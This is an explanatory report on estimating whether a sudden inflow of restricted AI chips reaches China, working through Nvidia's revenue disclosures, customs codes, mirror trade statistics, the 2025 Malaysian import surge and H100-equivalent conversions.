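# Detecting a sudden inflow of AI chips into a restricted country from trade data, company filings and released models

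## What observers are trying to detect

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. No public register records how many China holds, so research groups, journalists and financial analysts estimate the number from company accounts, customs statistics, court files, procurement notices, images of data centres and the models that Chinese developers release.

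If 300,000 advanced chips entered China this quarter, whether observers outside government noticed would depend on how the chips got there. Chinese buyers have taken chips at about that pace before. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts their purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip at about 1.5 million between its introduction in 2024 and April 2025, or roughly 300,000 a quarter. Those sales were legal, and readers of Nvidia's accounts could follow them. If the same number had been sold to a broker in Malaysia and then secretly shipped to China, the accounts would have shown sales in South-East Asia, and observers would have had to wait for a mismatch in trade figures, an indictment or a leak. If a Chinese company had rented the chips in Malaysia, none would have crossed the Chinese border.

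### Why the chips matter

A developer trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The total amount, called training compute, is roughly the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed it achieves, and the length of the run. With more chips, a developer can do a larger run in the same time, or more experiments before it.

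Running a finished model, known as inference, also takes chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that inference had become part of development because developers run models to produce synthetic training data and to let them practise on problems, and because newer models use extra computation to reason before they answer. An inflow of chips suited only to inference can therefore still help a country's developers build more capable models. IFP also cites the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

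### The controls since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced the first general limits on advanced chips in a press release titled *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. The limits took effect on October 21 and depended on a chip's arithmetic speed and the bandwidth of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which, according to ChinaTalk, came close to the banned A100 and H100 in arithmetic speed but had slower links.

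On October 17, 2023, the bureau extended the rules to the A800 and H800, as described in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less arithmetic speed but a large memory. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the US government told Nvidia on April 9, 2025 that the H20 would need an export licence, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. The US lifted the curbs in July, but China then restricted H20 imports, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

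The present licensing regime began on December 8, 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. On January 15, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse such licences with case-by-case review, and capped shipments of a product to China at half the volume American customers had received. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

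Rented chips were the last to come under export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule in force since November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for chips destined for any data centre, in any country, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also added licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there will be re-exported.

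Each change in export rules also changes where outside observers can find evidence. While a chip is legal to sell to the country, its seller reports the revenue. After a ban takes effect, any remaining demand moves to brokers and shell companies, which have strong reasons not to report their sales.

### From the factory to a released model

Following a chip from its manufacture shows which records exist. It starts on a silicon wafer at TSMC, which publishes its revenue every month but doesn't break it down by chip model. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing each quarter, and Epoch AI uses that figure to estimate the number of chips. Its analysts use Nvidia's remarks to investors to split the revenue among chip models, then divide each model's share by its estimated price. They check the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation,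 which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million of the later Blackwell generation through October 2025. This method is much better for estimating how many chips exist than for finding where they went.

Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into servers, typically eight to a machine, so trade records from this point on mostly describe servers. Observers can look for evidence in these companies' financial filings, or compare the number of chips supplied with the number installed. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that far more chips leave the supply chain than data centres outside China appear to have installed. Some of the remainder is presumably in China, but it also includes any chips still in warehouses or in data centres elsewhere that the firm has missed.

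Export comes next, and Taiwan's International Trade Administration publishes monthly export figures by destination. These can change abruptly. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that shipments of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. The figure does not show whether Malaysia was using the servers in its own data centres or passing them on. Buyers were also hurrying to get ahead of a new American rule.

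In a trading hub such as Malaysia or Singapore, a server may change owners several times. Company registers list directors and shareholders, and shipment records list importers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined corporate and trade data from the region with Chinese government records to trace restricted chips. It searched a six-month window and counted only chips named in the documents, so it regards its findings as an undercount.

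China's customs administration publishes imports under HS codes, the international numbers that classify traded goods. Smuggled servers can appear openly in this data because, as Epoch AI points out, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. Exporters have more reason to hide the trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Licensed H200s, by contrast, should also appear in US export statistics, because the January 2026 rule sends them through the United States, where an independent laboratory must test samples before export.

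Once the server reaches a data centre, it leaves local traces, such as a tender, a loan secured on equipment, or a building with a new power supply. According to Chinese financing filings described by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Researchers can also start from the building. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

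The last trace is the model, which developers often publish with a technical paper. When Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, its own reports suggested that it might have used H20s. IFP calculated that training such a model on a cluster small enough to comply with American limits would have taken at least four months, and inferred that Tencent probably had a larger one. This evidence appears months after the chips arrive and cannot show how they entered the country.

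### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in strength that a bare count means little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e): a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second, divided by the same figure for one Nvidia H100. "Dense" excludes the higher speeds that makers quote for data in which many of the values are zero. Nvidia rates the H20 at 296 trillion such operations per second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so one H20 is

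296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.15 H100e.

ChinaTalk applies the same ratio when it converts 1,495,352 H20s into 223,658 H100e. Its conversion factors give very different meanings to an arrival of 300,000 chips:

| Chip | H100e per chip | 300,000 chips in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 45,000 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 95,000 |
| H800, H200 | 1.0 | 300,000 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 750,000 |

An observer who knows how many chips there are but not which model they are could misjudge their total computing power by a factor of almost 17. American regulators use a similar unit, total processing performance, which multiplies peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. The November 2026 rule on rented computing applies above 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

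Peak arithmetic performance understates the H20's capacity for inference. A model has to read its parameters from memory to produce each piece of text, so its speed often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the processor, than on arithmetic. The H20 has high memory bandwidth, and IFP estimates that it is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. On that figure, 300,000 H20s would do the inference work of 360,000 H100s, eight times what their H100e total suggests. The January 2026 rule also takes memory bandwidth into account, allowing case-by-case review only for chips that fall below limits on both bandwidth and processing performance.

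The H100e unit also leaves out networking. An H800 counts as a full H100, even though its slower links are a handicap when thousands of chips must exchange results during training. The unit also doesn't reflect software or the gap between specification and practice, which makes Huawei's chips especially hard to convert. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well they perform. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an alternative index for inference that includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. ChinaTalk, writing before that index appeared, acknowledged the gaps in H100e and used it because there was nothing better. Even peak speed is not always public, and ChinaTalk left out small Chinese makers such as Tsingmicro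 and Sunrise because it could not find specifications for their chips.

### Four quantities under one name

Writers use "China's compute" to mean at least four things. The narrowest is the chips physically inside the country, whoever owns them. Customs records provide evidence about this quantity, and Epoch AI's smuggling study covers only chips that crossed the border.

The chips that Chinese companies own are a different set from the chips in China, because some are abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from elsewhere. Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI cautions in *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use.

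Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought Nvidia servers, placed them in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and others. Grunewald cites reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, an arrangement that begins to resemble ownership. Renting can leave almost no trace in China. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

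The last quantity is the number of chips in use, which excludes those waiting in warehouses for power or networking equipment and those that have failed. ChinaTalk does not subtract burned-out chips from its count, and notes that Nvidia would not service smuggled ones.

Estimates that seem to conflict may measure different things. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e includes about 1 million that Chinese users access remotely. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies a total of around 2 million, which nearly matches ChinaTalk's figure without the remote chips. Comparisons between countries can also mix different measures. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the chips installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, so an American data centre with a Chinese tenant can be counted for both countries.

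### Detecting an inflow and measuring a stock

The compute stock at the end of a quarter equals the stock at its start, plus the inflow, minus the chips that owners retire. Observers can't find the inflow by measuring the stock twice, because the errors are too large. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for all Chinese compute runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, a width of 3 million. An arrival of 300,000 H200s is a tenth of that width, so a new estimate of the total would not reveal it.

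A record that doesn't accurately measure how many AI chips a country has can still reveal a sudden inflow, as long as the share of arrivals it captures stays steady. Suppose customs data capture 25% of arriving chips. If the true inflow rises from 40,000 chips a quarter to 300,000, the recorded inflow rises from 10,000 to 75,000, so the jump is clear even though the totals are far too low. But if importers begin to declare servers under another code, or a trading hub starts to enforce its reporting rules, the recorded inflow will change even if the true inflow hasn't.

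Estimates of the stock can jump because the estimator learns about earlier shipments. ChinaTalk's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China during 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth about $2.5 billion. The increase came from a court document about chips that had moved months earlier.

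## What Nvidia's accounts show about sales to China

Nvidia has to publish a table of its revenue by country every quarter because its shares trade on an American stock exchange. While Nvidia could legally sell the H20 to China, this table was the best public evidence of how many AI chips Chinese companies were buying. It comes out fairly promptly. The report for the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025 was published on May 28, about four months after the first sales it covered. But the table is in dollars, and it combines AI chips with everything else Nvidia sells, including chips for video games and cars.

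### Three ways to assign a sale to a country

Nvidia often doesn't sell to the company that will use its chips. Its direct customers include server manufacturers and distributors, and many cloud companies buy from them. A seller in this position can assign revenue to the country where it sends the invoice, the country where it ships the goods, or the country where the customer has its headquarters. Three invented purchases show how much the choice matters:

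| Purchase | Invoice | Shipment | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company's Singapore office buys chips and has them sent to a server factory in Taiwan | Singapore | Taiwan | United States |
| A Chinese company's Singapore office buys servers for a data centre in the United States | Singapore | United States | China |
| A Taiwanese manufacturer buys chips for a server that a broker later takes to China | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan |

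Until 2025, Nvidia's table assigned sales to countries by where the customer was invoiced. Since then it has used the location of the customer's headquarters. Either is easy to confuse with where the chips were shipped. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) mistakenly describes the old basis as the shipping destination, which would have made the table much more useful for tracing chips.

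### The Singapore question

Nvidia's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025, which ended on January 26, 2025, listed $23.7 billion of revenue under Singapore, 18% of the company's total and more than the $17.1 billion listed under China. Two years earlier, the Singapore figure was $2.3 billion.

Nvidia said in a footnote that customers use Singapore to "centralize invoicing" and that the products almost always go elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. Some readers took the tenfold growth in Singapore's figure as a sign of smuggling, because it came just as the United States was cutting China off from the best chips. If the table had listed destinations, Singapore would have been taking in far more chips than it could plausibly use.

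Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) reports that Singapore's share of revenue rose to 20%, or $9.0 billion, in the quarter to April 2025. It attributes over 99% of the export-controlled computing products invoiced there to orders from customers based in the United States. That means customers from all other countries bought less than $90 million of controlled products through Singapore that quarter, enough for perhaps 3,500 H100s. This is strong evidence that most of the Singapore revenue did not come from chips on their way to China.

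Centralised invoicing doesn't rule out a smaller flow. Two percent of fiscal 2025 revenue is $2.6 billion, enough to buy about 90,000 H100s. The explanation also leaves out where the other goods went. A customer based in the United States may be a server maker that sells to somebody else, such as Supermicro. Prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of diverting servers. Customs records for Singapore and Malaysia are a better place to look for machines that pass through the region after Nvidia has sold the chips.

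### The change to headquarters

The Singapore line disappeared with the quarter to October 26, 2025, which Nvidia (2025) reported on November 19. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia explained that customers' headquarters gave a better picture of where its revenue came from, and restated earlier years to match. The restatement lets a reader compare the two bases for the same sales:

| Fiscal 2025 revenue, $ billion | By invoice | By headquarters |
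|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | not shown |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

Sales attributed to American customers rose by $16.2 billion, which fits Nvidia's account of which customers used Singapore for invoicing. But sales attributed to China also rose, by $7.9 billion, so companies headquartered in China must have been invoiced for at least that much outside China and Hong Kong.

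The gap then widened quickly. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia invoiced $5.5 billion in China. Restated figures for the first half of that year, published in Nvidia's report for the quarter to July 2026, imply that sales to companies headquartered in China were $9.7 billion in the same quarter. Chinese companies were therefore invoiced at least $4.1 billion outside China in three months, more than half the figure for the whole previous year. If Nvidia's 99% figure is right, very little of this was for controlled chips invoiced in Singapore. It may have included H20s, which were not on Nvidia's list of controlled products, as well as networking equipment and gaming chips, but the accounts give no breakdown.

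The new China line therefore measures purchases by Nvidia's direct customers with headquarters in China, wherever the chips go. It includes chips that a Chinese company buys for a data centre abroad and chips that a Chinese server manufacturer buys for customers in other countries. It leaves out chips that reach China through an American or Taiwanese company.

Nvidia's reported revenue from China still responds to large changes in legal sales. After the H20 ban, it fell from $9.7 billion to $4.0 billion in one quarter. But a rise is hard to interpret. In the quarter to July 26, 2026, revenue from China reached $7.9 billion, up from $4.6 billion the quarter before. Nvidia put its licensed H200 shipments at less than 1% of data centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, so at least $7.0 billion came from other products. Nvidia's worldwide sales outside data centres were only $7.2 billion, so some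 of those other products were almost certainly for data centres. Licensed H200s could explain at most about a quarter of the $3.3 billion rise, so the rise is not a reliable measure of additional chips entering China.

Nvidia no longer reports Singapore separately, so observers have lost a possible warning sign. A sale to a Singaporean broker now falls under "Other", together with sales to customers in Japan, Europe and the Gulf. But "Other" came to only $4.3 billion in fiscal 2026, so Nvidia cannot have sold more than that directly to intermediaries in South-East Asia that year. Anything larger would have had to go through a customer headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China.

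Such a flow could most easily go unnoticed in the revenue Nvidia reports for Taiwan, which reached $42.3 billion in fiscal 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data centre part was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24% could be worth up to $10 billion. Much of that presumably went to ordinary buyers in Asia and the Middle East, but Nvidia doesn't name the countries.

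### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's method of dividing revenue by price starts from Nvidia's worldwide revenue from computing products, so the geographic table matters only when the analysts estimate China's share. For the H20 the calculation is short:

H20 chips = (computing revenue × H20 share) ÷ average price.

Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2025 was $102.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 made up about 13% of this, or $13.3 billion. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue was also about 13% on the old invoice basis. Nvidia reported selling another $4.6 billion of H20s in the following quarter before the licence requirement took effect, which brings H20 sales over the two periods to about $18 billion.

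Nvidia does not publish the price. Epoch AI works from press reports, including one from Reuters of $12,000 to $15,000 a card in February 2024, and assumes an average of about $12,200 in 2024 and $11,400 in 2025. So:

- $13.3 billion ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.09 million chips
- $4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 0.40 million chips

The sum is about 1.5 million, very close to ChinaTalk's count. At 0.15 H100e each, that is roughly 220,000 H100e.

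The estimated number of chips is inversely proportional to the price, so if the true price was 10% higher, Nvidia sold 9% fewer chips. Epoch AI allows for prices of $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. At the highest prices in both years, Nvidia would have sold 1.24 million H20s, or 185,000 H100e, and at the lowest, 1.79 million, or 268,000 H100e. The share is also uncertain, and if it was between 11% and 15%, the range widens to between 165,000 and 300,000 H100e, although the extremes require the price and share errors to shift the estimate in the same direction.

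China's share of fiscal 2025 revenue is harder to determine because Nvidia changed how it assigns revenue to countries. The share was 19% by customer headquarters, rather than 13%. Applying 19% to computing revenue would raise the total to 2 million H20s, or 300,000 H100e. The lower share fits better with analysts' estimate, reported by Reuters and cited by Epoch AI, that H20 sales in 2024 were about 1 million chips and over $12 billion.

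A mistake about which chip the money bought does more damage than a mistake about its price. Using Epoch AI's price ranges for 2025, a billion dollars buys roughly the following:

| Chip | Assumed price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 12,500 |
| H100 or H200 | $25,600 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| B200 | $37,500 | 27,000 | 67,000 |

Nvidia's more expensive chips provide more computing power per dollar. If a billion dollars of sales assumed to be H20s were actually B200s, there would be a third as many chips but over five times as much computing power. The risk of this error was small for legal sales while the H20 was the only advanced AI chip that Nvidia could sell to China. It is now serious for the China line in Nvidia's accounts, because purchases for sites abroad may involve other chips.

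Some of Nvidia's computing revenue comes from software and rented computing rather than chips, and Epoch AI assumes this share is 1% to 5%. Nvidia also sells some complete servers, whose other components add to the price. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server sells for 38% more than the chips alone. Epoch AI thinks the average effect is much smaller, because other companies assemble most servers, and covers it by widening its price ranges.

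Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% above Nvidia's own total of 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% below Nvidia's 3 million. Price may explain part of the error. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, while Epoch AI's division of revenue implies $126 billion. These errors are small for a method that relies on press reports of prices. But Huang's figures leave out China, so the comparison doesn't test the H20 estimate.

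The method also makes a sudden inflow harder to detect, because Nvidia's quarters end in January, April, July and October, and Epoch AI interpolates its counts to fit calendar quarters, which smooths out a burst of sales. The method is becoming harder to apply as Nvidia's reporting changes. Our World in Data (2026), a research publisher that charts Nvidia's revenue, notes that the company changed its breakdown by market in the quarter to April 2026. The revenue table in the next quarter's report divides data centre sales by type of customer and no longer separates computing from networking.

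### Charges and forecasts

Nvidia has given its most precise figures on China when a rule changed and it had to explain the cost to investors. On May 28, 2025, seven weeks after the government told it that the H20 would need a licence, Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter just ended and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and commitments to suppliers, and it expected to lose about $8.0 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter.

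Nvidia sold about 400,000 H20s in the roughly ten weeks between the start of the quarter and the government's notice. It sold around 5,500 a day in that period, compared with 3,000 a day during the previous fiscal year. Seven weeks after the inflow stopped, outside observers could see from the sales figure that it had nearly doubled.

The $8.0 billion in lost sales shows how much Chinese buyers still wanted. At $11,400 a chip, it would have bought about 700,000 H20s in one quarter, or 105,000 H100e. Some of that demand presumably moved to Chinese chips, rented computing and smugglers. The charge is less useful for counting chips, because companies generally value unsold stock at cost rather than at the selling price, and because Nvidia's charge was smaller than it had forecast, since it could reuse some materials.

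Nvidia later disclosed much smaller amounts. Its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for fiscal 2026 reports about $60 million of H20 sales under licences granted in August 2025. That is enough for some 5,000 chips. The company had not yet earned any revenue from the H200.

Observers can use Nvidia's forecasts as a baseline. In February 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $78 billion for the coming quarter and assumed no data centre computing revenue from China. It made the same assumption in its $130 billion forecast that November, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the filing. This assumption is cautious accounting and doesn't mean that no chips will go to China. The November results included $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments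 despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

As Nvidia grows, sales figures given as a percentage of revenue can hide more chips. "Less than 1%" of data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026 could have meant as many as 35,000 H200s. In fiscal 2023, 1% of data centre revenue for the whole year was only $150 million.

### Other sellers, and what happens after the first sale

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, also reports earnings every quarter, and Epoch AI estimates AMD's chip sales in the same way. These estimates have the same weaknesses, and Epoch AI considers Nvidia's disclosures of total chip sales the most informative in the industry.

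Adding the revenue of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to Nvidia's would count the chips twice, because a server's price includes the chips inside it. A regional breakdown of server sales could show where the machines went next, but a reader would again have to know whether the company assigns sales to regions by invoice, shipment or headquarters, and how much of the revenue came from AI servers.

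A seller's accounts don't record resales by other companies. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer buys Nvidia chips, builds them into servers and sells the servers to a cloud company in Malaysia, which resells them to a broker who takes them to China. Nvidia records only its sale to the manufacturer, as revenue from Taiwan, because the later sales bring it no money. Its accounts would look the same if the Malaysian company kept the servers and rented them to a Chinese developer.

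The sums are also too small to stand out in Nvidia's accounts. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that compute equivalent to 312,000 H100s was smuggled into China in 2025. At Nvidia's prices, that would have cost about $8 billion if it was all H100s and H200s, and less than $5 billion if it was all B200s. That is between 2% and 4% of Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2026, when sales to customers with American headquarters grew by $72 billion.

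## What customs records show, and the problem of trading hubs

Nvidia's accounts cover only its own sales, but a server may cross several borders afterwards. At each border, someone has to declare what the server is, how much it is worth and where it is going. Governments publish totals of these declarations by category of goods, usually every month, but no category consists of AI chips alone.

### The codes for AI hardware

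The first six digits of an HS code mean the same thing in every country that uses the system, and countries can add further digits of their own. AI hardware can travel under at least four codes:

| Code | Official category | AI hardware it may include | Other goods it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers without screens |
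| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Accelerator boards | Ordinary graphics cards and other add-on units |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Accelerator boards | Memory modules, cases, circuit boards |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Chips not yet mounted on a board | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |

Customs officers classify goods by form and function, so a server with eight H100s has the same code as one that runs a company's payroll. The code for a board is less predictable, because one customs authority may classify it as a unit of a computer and another as a part. Export-control lists classify chips by speed, but published trade tables don't use those categories.

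Analysts therefore have to choose customs codes as stand-ins. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data platform OEC, uses 8542.31 for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers, and puts world imports in 2023 at $304 billion for chips and $35 billion for servers. The chip figure includes processors for phones and cars, while the server figure omits machines declared under 8471.50.

Taiwan's tables are even less detailed. According to Tom's Hardware, the public can see the trade agency's figures only by four-digit heading, and heading 8471 covers everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's most expensive servers.

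### Telling AI servers from other computers

AI servers are much more expensive than other computers, so analysts look for them by dividing a shipment's value by its unit count or weight. If each chip costs $25,600 and the rest of the machine adds 38%, a server with eight H100s costs about $283,000. Nvidia's own version weighs about 130 kg. The other prices and weights below are round numbers for illustration.

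| Item | Price | Weight | Price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | $800 | 2 kg | $400 |
| Ordinary server | $10,000 | 20 kg | $500 |
| Server with eight H100s | $283,000 | 130 kg | $2,200 |
| Single H100 card | $25,600 | 1.2 kg | $21,000 |

The average price across a whole customs code can hide AI servers. Suppose a country imports 100,000 notebooks a month for $80 million, and in one month it also imports 1,000 AI servers for $283 million. The average price rises from $800 to about $3,600, still far below the price of an AI server. The change from the previous month is more useful. Imports rose by 1,000 units and $283 million, or $283,000 per additional unit.

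Nanos and colleagues found that servers traded by Indonesia and Malaysia in 2026 had average values of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, higher than in American trade. A server with eight B200s would cost about $414,000, so they concluded that a meaningful amount of the trade was in AI servers. This conclusion depends on what importers counted as a unit. A rack of 40 ordinary servers would also cost $400,000, and some exporters may declare a rack as one item. Weight would help distinguish the two, because the rack of ordinary servers would be worth only about $500 per kilogram.

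Analysts also look at the route and timing of shipments. A jump in server imports is more suspicious in a country with few data centres, or soon after a ban elsewhere. But trade in these goods fluctuates even in quiet periods. In Federal Reserve data (2026), world imports of AI-related goods fell 17% between January and February 2022, months before the first chip controls.

Routes can also change after a new rule. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. If the report is correct, Taiwan's exports to those countries should fall, and an unexplained rise in exports to another country could point to a new route.

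### The surge to Malaysia in early 2025

In the spring of 2025 a user of the social network X noticed an extraordinary rise in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reported the figures, which came from Taiwan's International Trade Administration:

| Period | Exports to Malaysia, $ billion |
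|---|---|
| Average month in 2024 | 0.41 |
| January 2025 | 1.12 |
| February 2025 | about 0.6 |
| March 2025 | 1.96 |
| April 2025 | 2.74 |

Three different figures for March exports are attributed to the same Taiwanese agency. An earlier Tom's Hardware article gave $1.87 billion and TrendForce gave $2.40 billion, both for "computer systems". The third figure, $1.96 billion, is the only one that fits the four-month total of $6.45 billion that TrendForce also reported. Later revisions or different product groupings may explain the disagreement. All three figures are between four and six times the monthly average for 2024.

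Both outlets described the goods as GPUs, the type of processor that Nvidia makes, but heading 8471 also covers ordinary computers, which presumably made up some of the total. If the whole $6.45 billion had been spent on servers with eight H100s each, it would have bought about 23,000 servers, containing about 180,000 chips.

Malaysia was building data centres. The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China* put investment in them at over $25 billion in the 18 months to March 2025, or about $1.4 billion a month, including land, buildings and power equipment. Computer imports from Taiwan averaged $1.6 billion a month from January to April. New data centres could easily have used the computers imported in 2024, but they could have used all the computers in the surge only if operators were buying servers faster than the average pace of investment.

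Factories are another possible destination. TrendForce (2025) reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn had been assembling server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor since 2023, and that Supermicro's new capacity there could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. A rack factory may import finished servers, install them in racks and export the racks, so that none of the servers stay in Malaysia or go to China. Factories that assemble servers from parts account for less of the surge, because Taiwan exported only $61 million of computer parts to Malaysia in March.

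Stockpiling fits the timing well. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have limited sales of advanced chips to most countries, including Malaysia, from May 15. Buyers had good reason to take delivery before then, and imports were highest in March and April. The department announced on May 13 that it would withdraw the rule. If buyers had merely brought their orders forward, imports should then have fallen below their earlier trend for some months. But stockpiling explains only when the servers arrived, not where they went, which could have been a Malaysian data centre or a broker.

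American officials suspected brokers of diverting chips. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the Americans wanted to ensure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship".

Malaysia's overall trade fits more than one of these explanations. In its May 20 *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin*, the Department of Statistics Malaysia (2025) reported that total trade in April was RM40.3 billion higher than a year earlier, while the trade surplus fell by a third. April's computer imports from Taiwan exceeded the 2024 monthly average by about RM10 billion, equal to a quarter of that growth. One would expect a smaller surplus whether the imported servers stayed in Malaysia or left without being properly declared.

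The surge gives some idea of how visible a large inflow through one trading hub would be. Installed in eight-chip servers, 300,000 H200s would be worth about $10.6 billion, or $3.5 billion a month if shipped over a quarter. That is more than Malaysia's record month, which journalists were writing about by May 12. The same servers would be much harder to see in Taiwan's total exports. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) puts those exports at $574.3 billion for the first eight months of 2026, a third of it data-processing machines. The additional servers would raise exports of these machines by 15%, from about $24 billion a month, in a year when exports of all kinds grew by 44%.

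### Comparing both sides' records

Taiwan's exports to Malaysia cannot show whether the servers moved on. Mirror statistics can help, because the exporter and the importer keep separate records of the same trade. The comparison has five steps:

1. Choose a code and a period, and find the exporter's figure for goods sent to the importer.
2. Find the importer's figure for goods received from the exporter.
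3. Adjust for freight and insurance, which import values usually include and export values usually leave out.
4. Allow for goods that left in one period and arrived in the next.
5. Subtract one figure from the other, and compare the gap with the usual gap for similar goods or countries.

Smugglers have more reason to hide servers leaving Malaysia than entering China, so smuggling should make China's recorded imports larger than Malaysia's recorded exports. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, over six times what Malaysia recorded sending. She describes the data as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

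The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 11,000 servers with eight H100s each, or about 90,000 H100e. If the servers all had B200s instead, it would pay for about 155,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, so the Malaysian gap would account for 14% to 23% of that total.

Some common causes of mirror gaps are too small to matter here. Analysts often allow about 10% for freight and insurance. Subtracting that from the Chinese figure would still leave a gap of about $2.9 billion. The real cost is probably far lower, since a $283,000 server can travel by air for around a thousand dollars. Shipments that left in December and arrived in January also make little difference over two years.

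Gaps can be much larger when two countries use different rules for identifying the trading partner. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records imports by where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them. If a server made in Taiwan travels to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. They report that China's figure for servers from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for servers sent to China. The ratio is so high partly because Taiwan ships very few servers directly to China, so even a modest indirect trade would be many times larger.

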